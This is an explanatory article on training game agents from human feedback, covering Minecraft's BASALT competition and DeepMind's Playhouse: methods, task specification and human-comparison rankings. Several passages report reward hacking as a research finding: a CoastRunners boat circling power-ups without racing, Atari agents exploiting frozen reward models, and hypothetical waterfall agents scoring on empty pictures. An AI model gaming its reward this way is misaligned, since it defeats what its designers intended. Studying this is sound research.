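# Training agents from human feedback in Minecraft and simulated 3D houses

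## How agents learn from human feedback, and the two projects in 3D worlds

Between 2020 and 2023, two research projects trained agents to act in 3D game worlds, on tasks that nobody could write a program to score. One was BASALT, a competition in the building game Minecraft, which ran in 2021 and 2022. The other was a series of studies by the Interactive Agents Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. In both projects, people demonstrated the tasks, compared recordings of agents, or marked the points where an agent did well or badly.

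*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that after two years of competition, no agent had matched human performance on the Minecraft tasks. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that its best agents reached 92 per cent of the performance of human players in similar conditions. The two projects measured performance differently. Judges of the Minecraft agents watched two videos and picked the better one, while people in the simulated house gave an agent a series of short requests and judged whether it had carried them out.

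### Policies, episodes and rewards

An agent is a program that receives an observation at each time step, here mostly the picture on a player's screen, and returns an action, such as a key press together with a mouse movement. One run from a starting situation to an end is an episode, and the sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to what it does. In practice, the policy is a neural network that gives every available action a probability, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. A single picture is rarely enough to act on, since a door that the agent passed ten seconds ago is no longer in view, so the policy in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the first DeepMind paper in the series, takes in every observation since the start of the episode.

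Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and the training algorithm makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. The reward function is the program that computes the reward, so it defines the task. This program is easy to write for the arcade game Pong, because the game keeps score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. For these, the program would have to compute success from a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

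The BASALT organisers called the alternative "learning from human feedback". The *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) uses "feedback" more broadly than everyday English does, to mean any information about what the designer intends. A recording of a person doing the task therefore counts as feedback, even though it isn't a response to anything the agent did.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and marks

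Such recordings are demonstrations, and the plainest way to learn from them is behavioural cloning. The training algorithm goes through the recorded moments one by one and raises the probability that the policy gives to the action the human took. Formally, it looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

$$\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $a_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. Suppose that at some moment the human pressed the "forward" key and the policy gave that key a probability of 0.5. The moment contributes ln 0.5, or about −0.69, to the sum. If training lifts the probability to 0.9, the contribution rises to −0.11. The sum contains no term for whether the task succeeded, and every moment in it has the same weight.

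A pairwise preference asks less of the person, who only has to watch two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. People can do this for things they could not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. But reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and a person cannot supply millions of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices, and its output stands in for the missing reward function. The link between the output and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ is the total of the rewards that the model predicts over clip A, and $r(B)$ the total for clip B, then the probability that a person prefers A is

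$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If a model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If a person chooses A, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice) is 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pulls the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 per cent, so comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. The Elo system in chess likewise estimates the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73 per cent in this example to 71.

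The third kind of feedback consists of marks on a recording. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), annotators browsed through videos of five-minute sessions and marked the moments when the agent got closer to doing what it was asked, or further from it. For example, they gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the right object and a negative mark when it dropped the object on the floor. They made about 14 marks per session, and 5.1 million in all. DeepMind could still use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula by treating a positive mark as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one.

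### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Both projects drew on a training loop that Christiano and colleagues built at OpenAI and DeepMind. The loop runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare. In the third, supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. On eight tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the level that reinforcement learning reached with the true reward function. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first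 level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. When people gave all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

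A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations before this loop. Their agent first imitated an expert's play and then improved on it with a reward model, in nine Atari games. The demonstrations were meant to help with exploration, because an agent that starts out acting at random produces clips that are all about equally bad, and a person comparing them can give it very little information. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences without demonstrations led to no progress. With both kinds of feedback, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games after about 1,000 comparisons, and in Pong and Enduro it became better than the human expert, which imitation alone cannot achieve. Most of these comparisons, though, came from a program that read the game's own score. When contractors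 made the comparisons instead, the results were similar in most games and clearly worse in three. The team also froze some finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three games the new agents found loopholes, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The problem did not persist when people kept comparing clips during training.

### Minecraft and the Playhouse

Every game in these experiments had a score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against it. Atari is also a lenient test because the games themselves reveal much of the goal. Shah and colleagues pointed out in their proposal that agents driven by curiosity alone, with no reward, tend to score well on Atari games, because a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies. Christiano's and Ibarz's teams had removed some of these clues by hiding from the agent when it lost a life or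 when a game ended. The BASALT organisers wanted a world with so many possible goals that it would reveal little about any one of them.

Minecraft fits that description. A player walks through a computer-generated landscape of cubic blocks, digs blocks out, places them elsewhere and turns materials into tools, with no set purpose. MineRL is the software framework that connects learning agents to the game, and it includes recordings of human play. In the version that Milani and colleagues documented, an agent sees the player's view as an image of 640 by 360 pixels and acts through the keyboard and mouse 20 times a second. To make an item, it has to move the mouse through the crafting menu. The 2021 version was easier in this respect because agents did not operate the menus. Its recordings also included information from inside the game, such as the player's health and inventory.

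BASALT set four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, shut a pair of animals in a pen, and build a house in a village. Human players took an average of 60 seconds on the shortest task, the cave, and 391 seconds on the longest, the house. At 20 actions a second, that is about 1,200 and 7,800 actions. Both tasks lasted far longer than the one- or two-second clips that people had compared in the Atari work.

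*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's Playhouse, a smaller and more social world than Minecraft. It consists of adjoining rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, and the software shuffles the layout, furniture and objects for each episode. Two players each control a virtual robot that can walk around, grasp objects and move them, and they talk by typed chat. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers.

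The setters made up the tasks. In some sessions, the setter saw a general prompt, such as to ask whether some object existed, then looked around the house and improvised a request based on it. One setter given this prompt asked whether there was a blue duck in a room without furniture. In other sessions, setters could ask for whatever they liked. DeepMind first recorded pairs of people playing both roles, which gave 2.94 years of play with almost 780,000 different instructions. An episode lasted five minutes and held about four instructions, each taking 39 seconds on average. The agents learned the solver's role from these recordings, and then people played the setter with the agents as solvers.

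A BASALT team knew its four tasks months in advance, could train a separate agent for each, and could write code for the parts it understood. A Playhouse agent had to handle any request a stranger might type, but most requests were short tasks, and failing one did not spoil the next. Building a house in Minecraft, by contrast, requires a long series of actions that all have to fit together.

### Chronology

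DeepMind began in December 2020 with the Playroom, the forerunner of the Playhouse. The Playroom was a single L-shaped room that was different in every game, and games lasted at most two minutes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used 610,608 recorded games between people. Because training an agent live with people was impractical, a second learned agent took the human's place for part of the training.

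The first BASALT competition opened in July 2021. Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, led it with Cody Wild and Steven Wang of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Colleagues from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and the competition platform AIcrowd helped organise it. The finale was at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Also that December, DeepMind presented the Playhouse and an agent for it called MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), which learned from recordings alone, without any reward.

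In May 2022, DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* introduced the Standardised Test Suite, in which an agent takes over a recorded scenario partway through and people mark what it does next as a success or failure. This took less than a sixth of the human time needed for live testing. In a November paper, the team reported the agent it had trained on annotators' marks. The team started with an agent trained by imitation, like MIA, built a reward model from the marks, and used that model for reinforcement learning. By then, the project had collected more than 25 years of interaction between people and agents, by DeepMind's count.

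Stephanie Milani of Carnegie Mellon, Anssi Kanervisto of Microsoft Research and others ran BASALT again in 2022, this time emphasizing the adaptation of a large existing model. OpenAI supplied one, VPT (Video PreTraining), which had learned to play Minecraft by imitating online videos. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues counted 63 teams and 504 submissions, up from 37 and 271 the year before, though they suspected that much of the growth came from less experienced entrants.

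In December 2023 the organisers released data from the competitions as a public benchmark, *BEDD* (the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset). It contains 361 hours of human play, or 26 million image-action pairs. It also contains 3,049 human comparisons among 17 players: the 13 best teams of 2022, two human experts, an agent that acts at random and one that the organisers trained by behavioural cloning.

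## What makes a task hard to specify

A task is hard to specify when people can judge the result once they see it, but cannot capture that judgement well in a hand-written reward function. The BASALT papers also call such tasks "fuzzy". The term describes how hard a task is to score, not how hard it is to carry out, and tasks in Minecraft are often hard in only one of these ways.

To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools, and dig deep underground. Agents rarely manage it. According to Milani and colleagues, one version of OpenAI's VPT model got a diamond in 20 per cent of its attempts. But the task is easy to score, because a line of code can check the player's inventory for a diamond. The 2022 competition had a similar introductory track, in which the agent also had to make the diamond into a shovel. A program scored the entries, so nobody had to watch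 a video. It gave a reward for each new stage and 2,048 points for the shovel, and an entry's score was its best result in 20 episodes.

Making a scenic waterfall in Minecraft is easy for a player but hard to specify, because no line of code can check whether a waterfall is scenic. A player standing on a mountain with a bucket of water only has to empty it over an edge, and human players took an average of 84 seconds to make a waterfall and take a picture of it.

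BASALT's sister competition, MineRL Diamond, gave entrants a reward function and a fixed amount of computing and practice in the game. Its organisers restricted the methods to stop teams from building their own knowledge of Minecraft into the agents. BASALT allowed almost any method, including reward functions that entrants wrote themselves. In the discussion under the forum post *BASALT*, one of the organisers explained that anyone who believes reward functions are hard to write should be able to come up with tasks for which people are free to try writing one and still fail.

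### The case against hand-written rewards

The organisers set out that belief in their competition proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021). Their argument starts with the reward function, which is a reinforcement learning algorithm's only information about the goal. The function's values therefore define the best behaviour in every possible situation, including those the programmer never thought of.

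The designer of a reward function has only some situations in mind. To get the function right everywhere, the designer would have to list every outcome that matters in advance, which Milani and colleagues consider difficult in practice. The function is therefore better understood as evidence of what the designer wants, and this evidence can be incomplete or wrong. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the highest reward, and that behaviour may not be what the designer wants.

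The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which the player also earns points by picking up power-ups. An agent trained to maximise the score found that it could circle forever through the same power-ups. It scored far more than it would have by racing, and it never finished the race. For a human player, a high score and a good race presumably go together, so the score is decent evidence of good play, but it is not a complete definition of it.

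Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need ways besides the reward function to tell an agent what they want, such as demonstrations and comparisons. They mention text summarization as a case where this had already worked. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, because the details that matter differ from article to article. But a model that imitated human summaries and then learned from people's comparisons did well.

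The argument also applies to rewards that a network has learned from people. Once researchers stop updating a reward model, reinforcement learning maximizes its output, errors included, just as it would with a hand-written function. Ibarz's team found that Atari agents trained on frozen reward models exploited loopholes in them. So the argument supports continuing feedback during training more strongly than it supports learning rewards from people in the first place.

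In his newsletter, Shah pointed out that any program that could grade the agents could also train them. A task with an automatic grader would have a reward function after all, which is why BASALT used human graders.

### Test beds that reveal the goal

Researchers had usually tested methods of this kind as Christiano's team did, by checking the trained agent against a score hidden from it. This test is sound only if an agent that received no feedback would score badly.

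*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games using only a curiosity reward, which was higher when the agent reached situations it could not yet predict. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that an episode had ended. They still learned to score, in some cases about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In some of these games, a mistake sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent can already predict, so curiosity alone rewards it for staying alive and getting further.

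A later curiosity method, *BYOL-Explore* (2022), used the game score to measure how well its agent explored, on the grounds that a high score requires visiting many parts of the game. This correlation makes the score a poor test of whether an agent has learned a goal from people, since the agent could score well just by exploring.

The robot example involves Hopper, a simulated leg that should hop forward. An imitation method called GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that a given step came from an expert and not from the agent. A common version pays the agent

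$$r = -\ln(1 - D)$$

for each step. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5. The agent then receives ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever it does, so the reward contains no information about the expert at all. But an agent that stays up for 100 steps collects 69 points and one that falls after ten steps collects 7, because a fall ends the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes this bias in general terms: a reward that is always positive works as a bonus for survival, and the formula had done well on tasks that need such a bonus. On Hopper, Shah and colleagues report, the constant reward was enough for 1,000 points, about a third of what an expert gets. Shah describes the resulting behaviour as standing still. A person who was asked whether the robot was moving quickly to the right would have given it a very low mark.

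Researchers also tend to adjust a method's settings until its score goes up, which means they use the reward function that the method is supposed to do without. Shah suspected that published results overestimated these methods for this reason. BASALT has no true score, so this mistake is much harder to make.

### The four Minecraft tasks

The table gives the conditions of the 2022 competition. The starting items come from the MineRL documentation, and the human times come from *BEDD*. In all four tasks, the agent ends the episode by pressing the escape key.

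| Task | Starting place | Starting items | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Plains | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Waterfall | Mountains | Water bucket, stone pickaxe, stone shovel, 20 cobblestones | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Animal pen | In or near a village | 64 fences, 64 gates, one carrot, one wheat, one portion of wheat seeds | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| House | In or near a village | Stone axe, stone pickaxe, 64 each of 28 materials, including logs, sandstone, glass panes and dyes | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

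Milani and colleagues reproduce the instructions from the competition's web page. The instructions for the cave task are to "look around for a cave" and press escape once inside, without digging down from the surface.

For the waterfall, the agent has to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot from which to "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever is on the screen when the agent presses escape counts as the picture. (In 2021, the agent had thrown a snowball to mark the moment.)

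The pen must stand next to one of the village's houses and have a gate that lets players in and out easily. It must hold at least two animals of the same kind (chickens, cows, pigs, sheep or rabbits) and no animals of any other kind, though the agent may kill any others that wander in. The agent has food to lure the animals. It must not harm the village.

The agent must build a house "in the style of the village" in a suitable place, such as beside the path, again without harming the village. It then gives a short tour by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof come into view.

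A program that could read the game's internal state could easily check much of this, such as the number of animals in a pen, their species and whether there is a gate. Only a few phrases are hard to specify, and they are hard in different ways.

"Beautiful" and "scenic" are vague qualities. People recognise them, with some disagreement, and cannot list what they consist of.

The style of the house has to be judged against the other houses in the village. Desert and snow villages use different materials, so no single blueprint suits both. Copying a neighbouring house isn't ideal either, because the organisers wrote that they were more interested in slight deviations within the same style. A program that measured the similarity between two houses would therefore also need a limit above which they counted as too similar.

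The ban on harming the village is a side constraint, a limit on how the agent may carry out its main task. The web page gives three examples of harm, without claiming that the list is complete: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. It also allows the agent to reshape the ground around a house to make room. A program that penalized every block changed near a house would therefore punish permitted work. If the program checked only for the three examples, it would accept a new pen whose fence blocks a villager's front door.

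### A reward for the waterfall

Suppose a programmer with full access to the game's state tries to write a reward for the waterfall task anyway. A plausible first version pays one point at the end of the episode under two conditions:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \geq 10 \text{ and } v \geq 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the number of blocks that water from the agent's own bucket falls, and $v$ is the share of the final picture that shows falling water. The condition on $h$ rules out puddles and existing waterfalls. Excluding existing waterfalls matters because the organisers' own imitation-trained agent of 2021 learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make any. The condition on $v$ forces the agent to turn around and look at the waterfall.

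An agent can earn the point by emptying its bucket over a cliff, climbing down and walking towards the water until it fills the screen. Then $v$ equals 1, and the picture is a blue rectangle. The agent can also stay on level ground, stack a dozen of its cobblestones into a pillar under its feet, pour out the water at the top and step back. That picture shows a blue column on a patch of grass. The program gives both behaviours full marks, but hardly any judge would call either picture scenic.

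The programmer can add conditions to fix this. Capping $v$ at 0.5 excludes the blue rectangle, but also a good close-up taken from behind the falls. Requiring the water to run down a natural cliff excludes the pillar, but also any attractive aqueduct. Neither condition excludes a picture taken in the dark or one in which a dirt bank hides the view. Each new condition deals with a failure the programmer has already thought of, which is the weakness the organisers' argument predicts.

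In the 2022 competition, judges answered separate questions about each pair of recordings, so Milani and colleagues could compare the players point by point. The agent from the winning team, GoUp, made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but it did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A program that checked only for a waterfall would have missed those weaknesses.

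### Vague requests in the Playhouse

Single words caused the same problem in DeepMind's simulated house. DeepMind gives the example of the request "put the ball close to the box". If the reward rises as the ball gets closer to the box, the best place for the ball is inside the box, which is probably not what the speaker meant. A minimum distance would fix this for one ball and one box, but the same distance might not suit a toy car and a bed.

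Even a simple word like "lift" must be defined before a program can check whether an agent has done it. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* explains that when the team scripted tests for some requests, it had to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted, and how that height should vary with the object. Open-ended questions, such as "what are you looking at right now", were even harder to score by program.

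A more basic obstacle in the Playhouse is that players made up their requests on the spot. Even if each request were easy to score, nobody could have written all the scoring programs beforehand.

### Is finding a cave hard to specify?

Of the four Minecraft tasks, finding a cave fits the definition least well. A program that can read the game's state could probably check whether the agent has rock overhead, whether the space around it is natural, and whether it dug its way in. Some borderline cases would remain, such as a shallow overhang or an open ravine. *BEDD* treats "Found Cave" as a label that a recording either has or lacks, but counts style matching among the qualitative criteria.

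The share of comparisons that judges call a draw is a poor measure of how fuzzy a task is, since two agents that both fail to build a pen will tie however precise the instructions are. Judges called a draw in 44 per cent of the pen comparisons, but in only 28 per cent for the cave and 31 per cent for the waterfall, even though the waterfall is supposed to be beautiful. Milani and colleagues read the high figures for the pen and the house as a sign that the agents were difficult to tell apart on those tasks.

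Finding a cave remains hard to specify in the competition because entrants could not take any information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers provided, even during training. The proposal's example is a signal for whether the agent is in a village, which a team might have wanted to use as a reward. When a reader of the forum post asked about using the game engine to generate pictures of trees and training a tree detector on them, the organiser said no. The 2022 rules on AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition* page kept the ban but allowed hand-written rules and computer vision. The ban was meant to keep the tasks realistic, since a robot in a real landscape has a camera but no data on where the caves are.

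Under this rule, a reward for finding a cave has to be computed from the picture on the screen, so it is no longer easy to write. GoUp labelled 10,000 images by hand as showing a cave or a hole and trained a detector on them. Such a detector could serve as a reward, but not a hand-written one, because it is trained on people's labels, which are human feedback in BASALT's broad sense of the term. So whether a task is hard to specify depends partly on what the program is allowed to read. A reward for finding a cave is hard to write only if the program can't read the game's memory, whereas a reward for a beautiful waterfall would be hard to write even if the program could read every block of the landscape. Finding a cave is close to a kind of task that, Shah wrote, the organisers had considered but not liked as much, in which they could grade from the game's state while entrants could not.

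The same forum reader also worried that the competition might reward methods that would never carry over to harder tasks, because the waterfall task seemed solvable with hand-written rules and no machine learning, given a great deal of work. The reader thought that following arbitrary instructions in natural language would have been a safer choice. The organiser admitted this risk. The team had dropped a couple of candidate tasks because of it, and was betting that solving the remaining four with rules would take more effort than learning from demonstrations. The results were mixed. GoUp won in 2022 with scripts for parts of every task, but it needed trained networks for the rest and still ranked far below the human players.

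### Specifying a task in words

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, may offer a way around this problem. In 2026, a programmer could give such a model the competition's paragraph about the waterfall and the agent's recording, ask for a mark out of ten, and use the mark as a reward, without having to define "scenic". If the marks agreed with those of human judges, the waterfall task would fail Shah's test for a good BASALT task, because an automatic grader would exist.

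The tasks were described in words from the beginning, and the judges worked from the same descriptions as the entrants. For 2021 the organisers also planned to show the judges calibration examples, which were recordings with an indication of how good each one was. Evidently the organisers did not expect the descriptions alone to be enough, even for people. A model would have to fill the gaps in a description in the same way as the judges, including what "don't harm the village" leaves unstated.

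*BEDD* makes it possible to check this. In 2023, Milani and colleagues proposed automated evaluation as a quick aid during development, with people still making the final judgement. They published the human comparisons partly so that others could build such evaluators. One could show a model the two videos from each of the 3,049 comparisons and count how often it picks the same winner as the judge. The count should be separate for each question the judges answered, since a model might recognise caves reliably but judge the style of a village poorly.

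Good agreement on those videos would justify using the model to rank similar agents, but not yet training an agent on its marks. None of the 17 players in the data had learned to get high marks from that model, whereas an agent in training would search for whatever earns them and might find the equivalent of the blue rectangle.

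## Ranking Minecraft agents by human comparison

The BASALT organisers ranked the agents by having people compare them, since no program could score a scenic waterfall or a house in the style of a village. They recorded every submitted agent on a fixed set of world seeds, the numbers from which Minecraft generates its landscapes. A judge read the task description, watched recordings of two agents, and either chose the one that had completed the task better or called a draw. Both recordings in a pair came from the same seed, so neither agent could win by starting closer to a cave.

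In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues chose to compare agents with each other rather than score each one separately because agents often complete only part of a task. It is unclear what score to give an agent that fences off three sides of a pen and then wanders away, but a judge can more easily decide that it did better than an agent that walked into a lake. Scores would also have to mean the same thing for every agent.

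### From choices to ratings

The organisers turned the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. Each player has a rating $m$, the best estimate of its skill, and an uncertainty $s$, the standard deviation of that estimate. The model behind TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies around its skill from match to match, with a standard deviation of β, and that the better performance wins. The TrueSkill documentation includes code for the chance that one player beats another, which amounts to

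$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50 per cent and 1 to 84 per cent. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it uses Φ instead of the logistic function and accounts for uncertainty in the ratings. It ignores draws, which occur in the full model when the two performances differ by less than a set margin.

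The competition's retrospectives do not give a value for β, so this example assumes 25/6, or about 4.17, the default in an implementation documented on docs.rs. Suppose agent A has a rating of 25.3 and agent B a rating of 25.0, each with an uncertainty of 0.7, which was typical in 2021. The denominator is then √(34.7 + 0.98), or 5.97, and the result is Φ(0.05), so A has a 52 per cent chance of winning the next match.

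The probability that A is the more skilful agent is Φ(0.3/√0.98), or 62 per cent. The formula omits β because the luck of a single match doesn't affect which agent is more skilful. To be 95 per cent sure, the organisers would need a gap of 1.6 between the ratings. More matches would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If A wins 52 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,400 direct matches, not counting draws, to distinguish that from an even chance.

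After each match, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down. The change is larger when the result is surprising and when the ratings are still uncertain, so a new agent's rating quickly approaches its skill level, while an established agent's rating hardly changes. A draw brings the two ratings closer together. Milani and colleagues give the Elo system's lack of an uncertainty estimate as one reason for choosing TrueSkill.

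The default settings also include a small drift term, 25/300, which adds uncertainty before every match in case a player's skill has changed. With this term and the default β, an agent's uncertainty stops falling between 0.7 and 0.8, however many matches it plays. The 2021 figure of 0.7 is therefore consistent with the default settings, though the organisers may have used others. If they did use the defaults, the figure is partly a product of the drift term, which allows for changes in skill that a finished Minecraft agent doesn't undergo.

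### Combining the four tasks

An agent that finds caves well may be hopeless at building, so the organisers computed separate ratings for each task. To get an overall score, they had to put the four sets of ratings on a common scale. The usual method is to subtract the mean μ of all the agents' ratings on a task and divide by their standard deviation σ. But if all the agents are about equally bad at a task, σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns small accidental differences into large ones. Shah and colleagues therefore never divided by less than 1. An agent with a rating of $x$ on a task received

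$$\frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

and its overall score was the average over the four tasks.

The floor must have applied to the 2021 house task. Normalised scores have a standard deviation of exactly 1 when σ is above 1, but the published house scores run from −0.12 to 0.18 and have a standard deviation of only 0.09, which was therefore also the spread of the original ratings. The uncertainty in a single agent's rating was about eight times as large, so the order of the agents on this task was close to meaningless. Without the floor, normalisation would have scaled these small differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

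Dividing by 0.09 would have multiplied these differences by eleven. The floor also applied to the cave and the pen, where the spreads were 0.55 and 0.75. The published scores therefore make it possible to work out how the top four teams would have done without it:

| Team | Published score | Score without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
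| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

KAIROS would have fallen from first place to fourth. Team mina would have overtaken it mainly because of a house rating 0.18 above the average, a difference well within the noise.

As a side effect, the floor gives more weight in the final order to the tasks on which the agents differ most, whereas every task would otherwise count equally. KAIROS benefited from this, since it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and close to average on the other three. The trade-off seems reasonable, because a task on which nobody can tell the agents apart provides little evidence about which is best.

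### The ranking of 2021

In the first year, a small pool of hired contractors made the comparisons, and Shah and colleagues thank eight of them by name. The organisers collected thousands of comparisons, continuing until the ranking was reasonably stable. They also retrained the leading agents from the teams' code, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, to check that the retrained agents resembled the submitted ones.

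Even so, the top three were too close to rank reliably. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 per task gives about 0.35 for the average and about 0.5 for the difference between two averages. First and second place were only 0.06 apart, so by this calculation the chance that KAIROS was really better than obsidian was about 55 per cent. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that a second round of judging would have changed the order of the three. They saw a large difference between these three teams and the rest, but the gap of 0.50 between third and fourth place is only about one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one in six chance that those two teams are in the wrong order.

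During the competition, a public leaderboard was meant to show teams how they were doing. It also relied on human comparisons, and the organisers held a lottery with five awards to encourage people to contribute judgements. They still received too few judgements, and the final ranking was completely different from the public one. Teams also had no reward function to measure their progress, so they could hardly tell whether a change had improved their agent. Shah and colleagues recommended making the public leaderboard accurate or removing it.

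The judging also took longer than planned. The organisers announced the winners only about a week before the workshop where they were to present the results, and advised future organisers to allow three months.

### The judges of 2022

For the second competition, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Milani and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 10,000 jobs and had at least 99 per cent of their work approved. They also had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player and which blocks drop an item when mined by hand.

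The software chose one of the four tasks at random and then the pair of agents whose comparison would reduce TrueSkill's uncertainty the most. This saved effort by avoiding uninformative matches, such as one between an expert and an agent that acts at random. The judge saw the task description, examples of good performances with reasons, and both videos. The judge then chose a winner or a draw and had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters.

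The organisers read these justifications and removed 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicate or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 workers. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, and the most active gave about 10 per cent of the total, so no single worker's preferences could dominate the ranking.

Judges took about five minutes per comparison. The organisers had expected 15 minutes and paid $3.75 per answer on that basis, so the judges earned nearly $44 an hour. The whole evaluation cost $14,849, or almost $5 per valid answer.

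Across the four tasks, judges called 37 per cent of comparisons a draw. The organisers collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks, where draws were most common. The 2022 retrospective puts the previous year's draw rate at 80 per cent, citing the 2021 retrospective, which does not state a rate.

Milani and colleagues saw the lower draw rate as a sign that their procedure worked, but warned that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers might explain it. The agents had also changed, since many in 2021 could not get around the landscape properly, while all of those in 2022, which could build on VPT, were able to. In 2022 the pool of players also gained two human experts and an agent that pressed buttons at random. Any comparison with one of these three is likely to have a clear winner, which lowers the draw rate even if the submitted agents are as hard to tell apart as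 before. The two rates are therefore weak evidence that either the agents or the judging improved.

### Scores without a fixed scale

A score based on comparisons is meaningful only within the group of agents compared. Each year's scores are normalised to average zero, so they could stay the same even if every agent became twice as good at finding caves.

Scores from different years are not comparable for the same reason. Team KAIROS scored 0.67 in 2021 and −0.36 in 2022 with a new agent. The new agent may have been worse, or it may have been better but faced stronger opponents. The two human experts in the 2022 pool also raised the average, which lowered the other scores.

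Including the same experts and a random agent made the 2022 ranking more informative. The experts, two of the *BEDD* authors, played the tasks on the same ten seeds as the agents and scored 2.17 and 2.43 overall. The random agent scored −1.35. GoUp, the best entrant, scored 0.73, which was far below a good player, and a ranking of the entrants alone would not have shown that gap.

The scale between these reference points is still hard to interpret. GoUp's score lies a little more than halfway from the random agent to the experts, but that distance depends on how often the judges preferred one player to another, so it doesn't measure how much of what an expert does the agent achieved. If the experts won almost every match, the results would show that they were much better but not how much better, and TrueSkill's assumptions would largely determine the gap in scores.

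Milani and colleagues published the recordings and the judging software so that researchers could add a new agent to the ranking. Researchers would only need to compare the new agent with the 17 existing players. This makes results from different years comparable as long as the later judges have similar standards. The 2021 scores can't be compared with the newer ones unless someone judges that year's recordings against the newer recordings.

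### Separate questions about each agent

In 2022, the judges also answered six to ten more specific questions about each pair, because an overall choice does not show why one agent won. For some questions they ticked a box for each player that had achieved a particular thing, and for others they chose the better player. These answers brought the number of judgements in *BEDD* to 27,905.

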